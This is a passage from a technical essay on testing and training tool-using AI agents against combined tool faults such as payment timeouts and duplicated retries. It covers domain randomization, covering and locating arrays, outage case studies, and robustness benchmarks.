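Instead of drawing a boundary, a trainer can adapt the probability of every combination. Tiboni and colleagues express this as an optimization problem:

maximize H(ν_φ) over θ and φ, subject to G(θ, φ) ≥ α

Here ν_φ is the distribution of the environment's parameters and H is its entropy, which measures how spread out it is. G is the probability that the policy with weights θ succeeds in an environment drawn from ν_φ, and α is the success rate the trainer requires. In practice, the method alternates between training the policy and updating the distribution, and limits how far the distribution can move in one update.

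To judge a new distribution, the method reuses the K episodes it has just trained on and gives more weight to those that the new distribution would produce more often:

Ĝ = (1/K) · Σ_k [ν_new(λ_k) / ν_old(λ_k)] · success_k

Each episode therefore contributes to the update of every parameter. The formula uses the full combination λ_k, so the data needed to detect an interaction between parameters are available.

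However, the distribution itself cannot represent the interaction, because it still draws each parameter independently. The Gaussian version in the paper's appendix does the same, and Tiboni and colleagues add that it may generalize worse towards the corners of the parameter space because it concentrates on the middle. The objective does not require independence, and works with any family of distributions for which the trainer can compute the entropy and the distance from the previous distribution.

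Allowing dependence would not be enough to exclude the bad corner in the two-fault example. The agent succeeds 84% of the time even when both severities are uniform over their full ranges. Tiboni and colleagues use α = 0.5, so their constraint would have no effect and the distribution would spread over the whole square. At α = 0.99, the constraint does have an effect, and the best independent distribution has the same entropy as a uniform distribution over about 67% of the square, compared with 87% for the best joint distribution. In simulated locomotion tasks, however, policies trained with α = 0.5 generalized better than those trained with α = 0.9, probably because they met a wider variety of environments.

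*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) assumes independent Gaussians for simplicity and suggests more expressive models, such as autoregressive flows, as future work. A flow turns simple random noise into a complicated joint distribution through a series of reversible steps, and it can represent any dependence between parameters. Some methods covered in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* fit flows or mixtures to recordings from real robots to learn which combinations of parameters could explain them. The equivalent for tool faults would be to fit a distribution to incident logs, which would show which faults tend to occur together but not which combinations the agent can handle.

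The flow-based study of gear insertion instead learns its distribution in simulation, maximizing expected return plus an entropy bonus, minus a penalty for changing the distribution too quickly. The study compares methods by coverage, the share of the full parameter space in which the final policy exceeds a set return. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Task | Randomized parameters | ADR | Uniform over the full range | Flow |
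|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 0.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Ant | 1 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Quadcopter | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Quadruped | 5 | 7.0% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Humanoid | 4 | 0.0% | 19.5% | 27.4% |
| Gear insertion | 3 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

The flow also did best on the ant and the quadcopter, which have only one randomized parameter each, so its ability to represent dependence between parameters cannot explain those results. More likely, it did best because the researchers chose very wide ranges in which the centre, where ADR starts, may be unsolvable. ADR for tool faults would not have this problem, since it starts with no faults. A fairer test of whether representing dependence helps would compare the flow with an otherwise identical method that draws each parameter independently.

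The physical experiment has the same limitation. The flow-trained policy inserted the gear in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 5 for ADR and 6 for uniform randomization. If the flow and ADR were equally good, a gap that large would appear about 14% of the time. The researchers also report that the flow sometimes made training unstable, and that a stronger penalty on change fixed this but slowed learning.

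The heating controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* also trained on a distribution learned by a flow. Compared with a controller trained without randomization, its costs were 51.4% lower on a simulated room with altered properties but 8.7% higher on the standard room. The study doesn't include a controller trained with independent randomization, so we can't tell how much the correlations contributed. There is therefore still little evidence, even in robotics and control, that modelling dependence improves the final policy.

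### Choosing combinations by regret or progress

A trainer could also choose fault combinations directly, for example by their regret, without describing a whole distribution. Regret is the gap between the best achievable result in an environment and the agent's result. It is low for combinations the agent has mastered and for impossible ones, where no policy could do better.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies regret to two-player games. Its method, MAESTRO, keeps a list of high-regret environments for each opponent and trains the agent on opponent-environment pairs. Choosing the opponent and environment separately can miss the most useful pair, because the opponent with the highest average regret may not have the highest regret in a particular environment. Choosing timeout severity and duplication severity separately could miss the most useful combination for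 the same reason.

Alternatively, the trainer can favour combinations on which the agent's success rate is changing. This method, called learning progress, does not require knowing the best achievable result. Both methods need a success rate for each combination, which can take many episodes. Five fault severities with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, or 160 if the trainer considers only pairs. Progress is also hard to measure. With 50 episodes at each of two points in training, a 10-point change in a success rate near 50% is only about one standard error.

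### When both extremes leave no solution

The main objection to joint tests is that two severe faults together may leave the agent no way to succeed. A failed pair test would then permanently stop both ranges from widening, and training on the combination could hurt performance. Tiboni and colleagues saw performance decline over time on two simulated robots, a walker and a swimmer, and suspect that harder or impossible environments destabilized training.

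A trainer can respond by filtering out unsolvable combinations. If the failing corner in the two-fault example is impossible, the filter removes it from both the tests and the training episodes, and both severity ranges can widen to 1. If the corner is only difficult, it stays in. This filtering is hard because the trainer has to distinguish impossible combinations from difficult ones.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, avoid this problem by deciding in advance which kind of recovery each episode allows. Their environment adds faults to existing benchmarks for tool-using agents, such as customer service tasks for an online shop. Every training episode follows one of three scenarios:

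| Scenario | What the environment blocks | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Original path open | Nothing permanently | Retry after an error |
| Switch needed | One of several equivalent tools, for the whole episode | Use another tool |
| No path open | Every tool that could complete the task | Stop and escalate |

To create more episodes that require a switch, they added five alternative tools to the shop, including one that finds a product by name instead of by ID.

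Each call to an unblocked tool still has a 40% chance of hitting one of nine random faults, with at most five faults per episode and at most two in a row on the same tool. Compound faults are therefore very common, and an episode with ten calls has a 95% chance of at least two faults. But after two faults in a row, the next call to that tool always works, so random faults alone can never block a path that the scenario leaves open.

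Training widens the conditions in five phases. The first allows two random faults per episode and always leaves the original path open. The last allows five faults, requires the agent to switch paths in 45% of episodes and leaves no path open in 25%. This resembles a shared severity scale, since one sequence of phases controls all the faults. One advantage is that it has been tested on language-model agents, and training in the environment improved their recovery on unseen tasks. However, it doesn't search for interactions between faults, because the random faults occur independently on each call and their rates stay fixed throughout.

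The guarantee of solvability has gaps. Three of the nine faults silently return incomplete, outdated or wrong data. The scenario ensures that a tool will respond, but not that its data will be correct, and a second call may return a different wrong value. More importantly for double payments, a call that times out in this environment never takes effect, so retrying it carries no risk of duplication, as Chen, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. This simplification makes a solution easier to guarantee, but it removes the uncertainty about whether the payment went through, which is what makes a payment timeout dangerous.

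A trainer could add that uncertainty and still control solvability. If the payment tool accepts idempotency keys, an episode with a timeout followed by a duplicated retry still has an open path, because the agent can prevent the second charge. If the tool offers neither keys nor a reliable way to check a payment, the right response may be to stop and report that the outcome is unknown, and the trainer would then have to reward that response. *Bench2Robust* gives no reward for stopping when every path is closed, because its designers worried that rewarding it would teach agents to give up too early.

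For combinations that don't fit into scenarios, the trainer needs another way to tell whether they are solvable. The agent's own attempts are unreliable evidence early in training. If it succeeds on a difficult combination 5% of the time, 16 attempts will all fail in 44% of cases, and the filter would wrongly discard the combination. The heating study instead uses a simple reference controller and penalizes simulated rooms that this controller cannot keep comfortable. This method is more consistent, but it may reject rooms that only a more skilled policy could handle.

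For the trip-booking agent, the reference could be a script written for the known types of fault. The filter would then reject a rate limit and a delay that together outlast the seat reservation, and accept a duplicated retry when the tool supports keys. The script should receive only the replies that the agent would receive. If it could read the simulator's hidden state, it could check whether a timed-out payment was still in progress and always make the right choice, so the filter would accept combinations that no agent could reliably solve from the tool replies alone.

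## Covering combinations and orders of faults

Testing faults in pairs can show that two severe faults defeat an agent together, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of faults. Ten faults form 45 pairs, and each fault may have several severities. Software testers have the same problem with program inputs and solve it with combinatorial testing, which puts many pairs into each test. This method assumes that most failures depend on only a few conditions at once.

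### How many conditions a failure needs

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large system for scientific data that NASA was still developing. They counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes, for example, the count is two. No failure in their data or in the earlier studies they reviewed needed more than six conditions. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, reports that in the NASA system one condition was enough for 67% of failures, two for 93% and three for 98%.

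If no failure needs more than t conditions, a set of tests that includes every t-way combination should trigger every failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say this requires that each variable have few distinct values and that the software not depend on complex sequences of events. The second requirement is a problem for agents because they work through a sequence of calls.

Summaries of this research disagree about what share of bugs testing all pairs would detect. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) says 70%, *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) says about half, and LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a range of 50% to 97%. Differences between systems probably explain much of the disagreement. In US recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs would have been enough to detect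 97% of the failures that researchers could analyse. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, it detected over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the bugs in two other components.

The data also leave out failures that nobody noticed or could explain. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough detail for a count, and the rest may have included the more complicated ones. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* still recommends covering 4-way to 6-way combinations for strong assurance, but says this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

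A condition in these studies can also be something other than a tool fault. If a trip fails only when the payment times out and the hotel's name contains an accent, the failure requires two conditions, but only the timeout is a tool fault. The counts therefore don't measure how many tool faults it takes to make an agent fail.

Even a test that contains the right combination may not detect the error. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) made 1,368 faulty versions of 37 programs from a train control system. Each version had one small error, such as an AND replaced by an exclusive OR. Tests that covered all pairs of input values detected 52% of the errors on average, and tests that covered all 4-way combinations detected 60%.

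Missing combinations were probably not the main problem, because the 4-way tests would then have done much better. The tests ran most of the code, covering 84% to 88% of branches on average. Some of the changes may never affect a program's output, in which case no test could detect them. The programs also contain timers and run in repeated cycles, so other errors may appear only if an input keeps its value for long enough.

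### Failures that need a sequence of events

Failures in distributed systems seem to need more events than the NASA figures suggest. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 severe, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing or processing data.

| Events needed to trigger the failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
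| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 5% |

One or two events were enough for 73% of these failures, compared with 93% for one or two conditions in the NASA system, though the two studies count different things. Many of the events were ordinary operations: 58% of the failures required someone to start a service and 32% required a client to write data, while 24% required a machine that the others could not reach. For the trip-booking agent, this is a reason to also combine faults with ordinary events, such as a user changing the travel dates while a payment is in progress.

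Order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event, or about 68% of all failures. Even with the right events in the right order, 26% of the failures were not certain to occur, because they also depended on timing or chance.

The 2015 version of *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* describes a failure in HBase, a distributed database. While HBase moves part of its data to a new server, it keeps a marker, which a master server deletes at the end of the move. If the new server crashes just after the deletion, the master gives the data to a third server and tries to delete the marker again. The deletion is not idempotent, so repeating it when the marker no longer exists causes an error that brings down the whole cluster. This does not happen if the new server crashes just before the deletion.

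The same research gives a good reason to test single faults first. Of the 48 failures that affected all or most users, 92% came from mistakes in handling an error that the software had already detected. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have revealed the mistake in 58% of these failures.

A recent outage shows how a single delay can combine with routine operations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how clients lost access to DynamoDB, a database service, in one region on the night of 19 October 2025. Clients find the service through DNS records, which list its network addresses. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of a second program apply them. The outage happened in four steps:

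1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the first program wrote many newer plans, and another copy applied the latest one.
3. As that copy began to delete outdated plans, the delayed copy finally replaced the latest plan with its own old one. It relied on its original check, which was no longer correct.
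4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed all the addresses.

None of the copies could then apply another plan, so engineers had to restore the records by hand, which took more than two and a half hours. The delay was the only abnormal event in this sequence. A list of fault pairs would not include this failure, and a test with a long delay would trigger it only if the clean-up ran at the wrong moment. An agent takes a similar risk if it checks the list of charges, works on something else, and then pays without checking again.

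The outage also cascaded to Amazon's system for managing physical servers, which needed DynamoDB to renew its leases on them. Many leases expired. When the database came back, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. AWS says it is building extra tests for this recovery process.

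### Fitting pairs into a few tests

A covering array is a table in which each row is a test and each column is a parameter. In an array of strength t, any t columns together contain every combination of their levels in at least one row. Sarkar and Colbourn write CA(N; t, k, v) for an array with N tests and k parameters that have v levels each. The number of combinations it has to cover is

C(k, t) × v^t

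where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k parameters. In a mixed covering array, the parameters can have different numbers of levels.

Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver*, give an example with a printer that has four settings, such as paper size and colour, with two values each. There are 16 possible tests and 24 pairs of values. Each test contains six pairs, so four tests would be enough if no pair ever appeared twice. That is impossible, and the smallest array has five tests. Replacing the printer settings with faults gives this table:

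| Test | Payment timeout | Lagging list of charges | Truncated hotel list | Hotel rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations: both faults, neither, and each one without the other. So the array is complete, although every pair of faults occurs together only in test 5.

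The savings are much greater with more faults. Ten faults with four levels each (absent, mild, moderate and severe) have 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible settings but only 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of levels. A single test contains 45 pairs, so it takes at least 16 tests to cover them all. Real arrays are somewhat larger than this minimum. Ahmed and colleagues compared 11 ways to generate arrays for seven parameters with four levels each, which have 16,384 possible settings:

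| What the array covers | Combinations | Theoretical minimum | Smallest array | Largest array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 336 | 16 tests | 23 tests | 28 tests |
| Triples | 2,240 | 64 tests | 112 tests | 208 tests |
| 4-way combinations | 8,960 | 256 tests | 472 tests | 704 tests |

The number of tests needed rises steeply with the size of the combinations covered, but only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

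Random tests also cover most pairs quickly, but the last few take much longer. If each test sets all ten faults to random levels, it has a 1/16 chance of including any given pair. After 50 tests, about 29 of the 720 pairs are still missing on average, and after 100 tests about one is. Sarkar and Colbourn observed the same pattern in larger arrays, where random rows do almost as well as carefully chosen ones at first but much worse towards the end. Their method therefore starts with random rows and then searches for rows that cover whatever is missing.

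These figures also mean that if each range is split into four equal parts, a few hundred ordinary ADR episodes will include nearly every pair of severity levels. ADR therefore doesn't need a covering array just to expose an agent to these pairs. But a covering array needs so few tests that a trainer can repeat each one and measure the agent's success rate on it, which ADR's averages don't provide.

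### Admitting one new level at a time

Covering arrays could also control how ADR widens its ranges. In the untested scheme proposed here, each fault has a few discrete levels. When a new level passes its single-boundary test, the trainer tests its combinations with the other faults before adding it to ordinary training.

Suppose timeouts gain a new level, and nine other faults have four levels each. The trainer has already tested the older pairs, so only the 9 × 4 = 36 pairs that include the new level remain. Each test can combine the new level with one level of each of the other faults, which covers nine pairs. Four tests cover all 36 if the trainer moves each of the nine faults to its next level after every test.

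Covering triples takes more tests. Each new triple combines the new timeout level with a pair of levels from two of the other nine faults, and there are 36 × 16 = 576 such pairs. The trainer therefore needs a pairwise covering array for those nine faults, with the new timeout level fixed in every test. This takes at least 16 tests, and probably between 20 and 30.

The full rule would work like this:

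1. Fix the fault at its new level, draw the other faults from the levels already in training, and check that the agent succeeds often enough.
2. Test the new level with every level of each other fault.
3. If the agent passes these tests, add the level to ordinary training.
4. If it fails one, find the combination responsible. If the combination is solvable, give the agent practice on it and test again. If it is impossible, exclude that combination and admit the level in all others.
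5. Test the new triples less often, for example after several levels have entered training.

The four tests in step 2 are cheap, but they contain too many faults. Each of the other nine faults is absent from only one of the four tests, so on average 6.75 of them are active along with the new timeout level. If every fault independently ruins 5% of trips, the agent succeeds in only about 67% of these trips even though no faults interact. The trainer can reduce this problem by activating fewer faults per test:

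| Other faults active in each test | Tests needed | Episodes, at 20 per test | Expected success without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.75 on average | 4 | 80 | 67% |
| 3 | 9 | 180 | 81% |
| 1 | 27 | 540 | 90% |

Three other faults per test looks like a reasonable compromise. Whichever option the trainer chooses, the pass mark should depend on the success rate expected if the faults didn't interact.

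A more basic objection is that the agent can't learn to handle a level that stays out of training until the agent handles it well. ADR avoids this problem by also training on its boundary tests, and the trainer could do the same here. But a few hundred episodes may not be enough to learn a difficult combination, so step 4 includes extra practice. The agent also keeps changing after a level enters training, which gradually makes earlier test passes less reliable, so the trainer should repeat a sample of those tests from time to time.

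### Getting the faults in the right order

A covering array specifies which faults occur in a test but not when they occur. A sequence covering array, to which the NIST guide devotes a chapter, lists orders of events instead. At strength two, each event comes before each other event in at least one sequence. Two sequences are always enough for this if one is the reverse of the other:

- truncation, rate limit, timeout, duplication
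- duplication, timeout, rate limit, truncation

Any two events, such as a timeout and a duplication, appear in one order in the first sequence and in the opposite order in the second. Three events have six possible orders, and each sequence contains only one of them, so covering all six takes at least six sequences.

The first sequence includes a timeout followed by a duplication, but it may not cause a double payment, because the timeout could affect the flight search and the duplication could affect the hotel reservation. If an episode has ten calls, there are 45 ways to put a timeout on one call and a duplication on a later one. Only one of them puts the timeout on the payment call and the duplication on its retry.

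The trainer can fix this by including the affected call in each level:

| Fault | Levels |
|---|---|
| Timeout | None; on the flight search; on the payment before the charge; on the payment after the charge |
| Duplication | None; of the first payment request; of the payment retry |

These two parameters have 12 pairs of levels, and two of the pairs put a payment timeout before a duplicated retry. Any array of strength two has to include both pairs, along with the other faults in the test, so the trainer no longer has to rely on a random schedule to put the timeout and the retry in the right place.

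The agent decides whether to retry, so the harness can't be set in advance to duplicate a particular call. It has to wait for a repeated payment request and duplicate that. If the agent asks a person for help instead of retrying, it may have made the right choice, but the test did not cover duplicated retries. The trainer should record this separately from a test in which the retry occurred and caused no harm.

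Some failures need even more precise timing, as in HBase. A payment in progress could finish just before or just after the agent checks the list of charges. With a random delay, it will only occasionally finish just after the check. The harness could instead wait for the check and then complete the payment, so that the most dangerous timing could be tested as a level like any other.

### Finding the combination responsible

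If test 5 in the five-test array is the only one that fails, the cause could be any of the six pairs of faults, or a combination of three or four. A locating array solves part of this problem. It arranges the tests so that each combination of the chosen size appears in a different set of rows, and the pattern of failures then identifies the cause. For four parameters with two values each, Konishi and colleagues found that the smallest array that can locate a single harmful pair has seven tests, two more than the covering array. With faults in place of the printer settings, it becomes:

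| Test | Faults present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Truncated hotel list, hotel rate limit |
| 3 | Lagging list of charges, hotel rate limit |
| 4 | Lagging list of charges, truncated hotel list |
| 5 | Payment timeout, truncated hotel list |
| 6 | Payment timeout, lagging list of charges |
| 7 | All four |

If a payment timeout and a lagging list cause a failure only when they occur together, tests 6 and 7 fail and the others pass. No other pair of levels appears in exactly those two tests, so the trainer can identify the cause.

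This conclusion depends on there being at most one harmful combination, with exactly two parts. A harmful combination of three faults would make only test 7 fail, and the trainer would wrongly blame the payment timeout and the rate limit, the only pair of faults unique to test 7. Allowing for two harmful pairs at once makes arrays much harder to construct. With 20 parameters at three levels, there are 1,710 pairs of levels but about 1.46 million ways to choose two of those pairs. According to Dougherty and colleagues, checking that an array distinguishes all these choices takes more than a trillion comparisons.

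An agent's results also vary between episodes of the same test. Suppose it succeeds in 50% of episodes with the harmful pair and 90% of all others. The table shows how likely the seven tests are to produce the right pattern, with tests 6 and 7 failing and the rest passing.

| Episodes per test | Successes needed to pass a test | Total episodes | Chance of the correct pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 15% |
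| 20 | 16 | 140 | 79% |
| 40 | 29 | 280 | 99% |

Dougherty and colleagues deal with unreliable results by building redundancy into the array. Each combination must appear in at least a chosen number of tests, and the sets of tests for any two combinations must differ by at least that many tests. A single misleading result is then less likely to point to the wrong cause. Unlike repeating the same test, this also places the harmful pair alongside different faults each time.

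The alternative is to start with the five-test covering array and investigate only if a test fails. If test 5 fails, for example, the trainer could rerun it four times, leaving out a different fault each time. If the agent succeeds when either the timeout or the lagging list is left out, but fails when either of the other two faults is, the timeout and the lagging list are jointly responsible. This takes nine tests if test 5 fails and five if it passes, compared with seven in every case for the locating array. Dougherty and colleagues consider such follow-up tests unsuitable for systems with random behaviour. But in a simulator, a trainer can repeat each one until the result is clear, so the objection is mostly about the extra runs required.

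### Impossible combinations and masked faults

Some combinations in an array cannot occur, such as a timeout and a truncation on the same call, or a duplicated retry with no reason to retry. Deleting every test that contains an impossible combination would also delete the other combinations in those tests. In the five-test array, a conflict between the rate limit and the truncated list would make test 5 impossible, and deleting it would remove all six pairs of faults.

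The trainer has to specify the constraints before generating the array. For the train control programs, an engineer supplied the permitted ranges and constraints. Locating arrays are less convenient when there are constraints, because the algorithm by Dougherty and colleagues produces only unconstrained arrays.

The same approach works for combinations that can occur but leave the agent no way to succeed. For example, the trainer can exclude a rate limit and a delay that together outlast the ten-minute seat reservation. Three four-minute waits would also be too long, although any two would be fine. A list of forbidden pairs could not express this, so the constraint has to limit the total waiting time.

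Masking is harder to anticipate because it depends on what the agent does. If the agent gives up at the rate limit in test 5, it never tries to pay. The test nominally covers six pairs of faults, but only the two hotel faults have occurred together. The trainer may spend weeks improving the agent's response to rate limits, unaware that the payment faults remain untested.

To prevent this, the trainer can count a combination as covered only if the agent encountered every fault in it. After each round, the trainer puts the remaining combinations into new tests that leave out the fault that masked them. Here, a new test with only the two payment faults would cover the most important missing pair. Arrays with fewer faults per test also reduce masking, which is another reason to prefer the version of the expansion rule with three other faults.

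### Choosing which combinations to test

Covering arrays treat all combinations as equally important, but most pairs of tool faults probably have nothing to do with each other. Lineage-driven fault injection, which Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein introduced in 2015, starts from a successful result and works backwards. It uses a record of what the result depended on to choose faults that could have prevented it. For the trip-booking agent, the search could go as follows:

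1. In a run without faults, the agent knows that it has paid because the payment tool confirms it. The confirmation is therefore the first thing to remove.
2. In the next run, the confirmation is lost, but the agent finds the charge in the list and does not pay again. The record now shows a second way to learn about the payment.
3. The third run removes both sources of information by combining a lost reply with a lagging list. If the agent pays twice, the search has found the harmful pair.

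With ten faults, the search would have reached this pair without testing the other 44 pairs. This information often seems to be available in distributed systems. Yuan and colleagues found that the logs contained every triggering event in 84% of the failures they studied, although the logs were noisy, with a median of 824 messages per failure.

Agents are harder to trace than ordinary software. A language model has every earlier reply in its context, so each decision could in principle depend on all of them. A record of tool calls shows what the agent read, but not what influenced its choice. The agent may also take a different route in the next run, so one successful run doesn't reveal every route it could take. The method is also best suited to faults that remove something, such as lost messages and crashes. A duplicated request adds something, so the trainer would have to look separately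 for actions that do harm when repeated.

Predicting the results of large combinations from smaller ones is another way to save tests. TestifAI (2026) estimates combined effects from smaller tests. A simple version of this idea assumes that three faults have no joint effect beyond those of their pairs. In the notation for success rates used earlier, the prediction on the multiplicative scale is

S_ABC ≈ (S_AB × S_AC × S_BC × S_0) / (S_A × S_B × S_C)

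Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of trips without faults and 85% with any one fault. If it succeeds in 76% of trips with any two, the formula predicts 68% with all three. If the rate for one pair is only 50%, the prediction drops to 45%. The trainer can then expect poor results with all three faults and can see which pair is responsible, so it makes sense to work on that pair before testing all three together.

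A prediction like this can save many tests, but it cannot reveal a failure that needs all three faults. In that case every pair looks harmless, the formula predicts a normal result, and the trainer skips the test that would have shown the problem. The trainer should therefore reserve some of the test budget for randomly chosen triples, even if their predicted success rates look fine. Triples that include a payment should get a larger share of these tests, because a double charge harms the customer more than a repeated hotel search.

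## What agents learn from single and combined faults

Pair tests and covering arrays find combinations of faults that make an agent fail, but the agent may not need to train on each combination. If practice with one fault at a time prepares an agent for two, ADR loses little by testing one boundary at a time. If it doesn't, the harmful combinations have to appear in training often enough for the agent to learn from them.

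### Two arguments about transfer

The case for separate faults extends the adaptation hypothesis behind ADR, that varied training teaches a policy to work out its conditions and adjust. It has four steps:

1. Training includes more situations than the agent can memorize.
2. The agent therefore learns a general procedure: it works out from earlier tool replies what has gone wrong, then responds to that.
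3. Two faults together leave the same signs as each fault alone.
4. The procedure therefore works on combinations that never appeared in training.

A large model could memorize a response to each of five faults, so much of the variety has to come from the tasks and from which calls the faults affect. Even then, the agent may learn to call the tool again after every error instead of diagnosing the fault, because retrying earns the reward whenever the error is temporary.

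When two faults occur together, an agent can't always recognize both. It may notice both a payment timeout and a truncated hotel list. But if a payment goes through, the response times out, and the list of charges hasn't updated yet, the agent sees a timeout and no charge, just as it would if the request had never arrived.

The opposing argument is that the best response to each fault alone can be wrong when the faults occur together. Suppose a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, and the list of charges can lag by up to three minutes. The table shows how many charges result from each of four rules an agent might learn.

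| Agent's rule after a payment timeout | Timeout only | Lagging list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Check the list, retry if the charge is missing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait three minutes, then check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In single-fault training, the last three rules each result in a single charge. If the reward includes any penalty for time, waiting scores slightly worse than checking at once, and there are no episodes in which waiting would help. More training of this kind would strengthen the habit of checking too early. An agent that learns to use the key is safe in all three columns, but single-fault training does not favour the key over an immediate check.

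The disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent can recognize the pair of faults before it acts, and on which of several equally rewarded habits it learns. An agent that reads the tool's documentation about the lag could work out the danger without training on the pair, but some of Li's agents tried this and still retried too early.

### What AgentRobustBench measures

The best evidence on transfer between different kinds of problems comes from *AgentRobustBench*, the benchmark that replaces a model's first tool result with an error. Only 6 of its 22 perturbation types are runtime errors. Zhou and colleagues group the types by the part of the agent's decision problem that each one disturbs.

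| Group | Types | Example | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | The user's request contains typos | Under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | Two tools have the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | 6 | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |
| Transition (runtime errors) | 6 | The first tool call times out | About 30 points |

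The benchmark has 199 tasks and 3,522 perturbed versions. The 21 models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. The team trained two of the models. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 40 points to runtime errors, while the 8-billion version lost 30. All of these models are well behind the current frontier.

### Training without runtime errors

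The same paper uses a training method called ToolRL-DR to test whether practice with the other three groups also helps with runtime errors. The method trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with an existing reinforcement learning recipe called ToolRL and changes only the data. It replaces about 4,000 clean samples with 3,905 perturbed ones, drawn uniformly from the 16 types that don't involve runtime errors. The mix stays fixed, so the range of perturbations doesn't widen as the model improves.

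| Model | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy with runtime errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ToolRL training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| ToolRL on clean samples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| ToolRL-DR on perturbed samples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

The drop shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the model never trained on a runtime error. A second version with half clean and half perturbed samples had nearly the same drop, 23.2 points.

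But the 27% is relative to the model trained on clean samples. The original model already dropped 23.7 points, almost the same as ToolRL-DR's drop. Clean training seems to have made the model worse at handling errors, and perturbed training avoided that damage. A version with supervised training on clean samples supports this reading, since its accuracy with runtime errors was only about 2%. ToolRL-DR still beats the original model by 4 points when errors occur, but also by 3.5 points when they don't. The experiment is good evidence for training on perturbed samples instead of clean ones, but weaker evidence that the perturbed samples taught recovery.

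Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. Their breakdown of the failures, converted here from percentages to counts, fits that explanation:

| Result in 1,194 tests with runtime errors | Clean samples | Perturbed samples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call after the error | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No further call | 380 | 240 |

The model gave up 140 fewer times, making 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. When the model trained on clean samples made a wrong call, it typically retried the same tool with slightly different arguments. Such a retry could be particularly dangerous with a payment tool. If the client computes its idempotency key from the content of the request, the changed arguments would produce a new key, and the service would accept the retry as a new payment.

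### When persistence earns full marks

After the injected error, a model gets full credit for calling the correct tool again and none for giving up. This rule makes sense for the benchmark's task of looking up the capital of Brazil, because a second lookup does no harm.

The same rule cannot show whether a persistent agent would pay twice. The harness returns the error in place of a real result, so the retry has no completed action to duplicate, and the score depends only on the call. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this limitation, but it follows from how they score. An agent that responded to a payment timeout by checking the list of charges would probably score zero, because its next call would not match the expected one.

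The rule is also odd for some other errors. When an error message says the credentials are invalid or expired, the expected response is still to repeat the original call. A model also gets full credit for retrying after a rate limit, no matter how soon it retries. A high score on runtime errors therefore reflects how readily a model retries more than how well it tells errors apart.

Two small tests in the paper's appendix come closer to testing compound faults. Both used the model trained on clean samples. In one, the timeout recurred on each retry, up to three times in all, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. If the model had to make the correct call three times, each with a 47.7% chance of success, it would succeed 10.9% of the time. Repetition alone could therefore explain the fall, so the result isn't evidence that repeated timeouts make one another worse.

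The other test combined typos in the request with a misleading set of tools. Accuracy was 6.9% with the misleading tools alone and 6.9% with both. This is little evidence about how the two faults interact, because accuracy with the misleading tools alone had little room to fall. If typos had lowered accuracy by the same proportion as on ordinary tasks, it would have been about 6.1%, a difference of roughly one task.

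Zhou and colleagues also measured transfer more directly, training one model on observation and action perturbations and another on these plus reward perturbations, with the same number of samples. Accuracy on reward perturbations was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on the other two groups and 30.3% after training on all three. Training on the other two groups therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement from training on all three. The same may not hold for combined faults, where the agent has trained on each fault separately but never on both at once.

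### Training with injected tool failures

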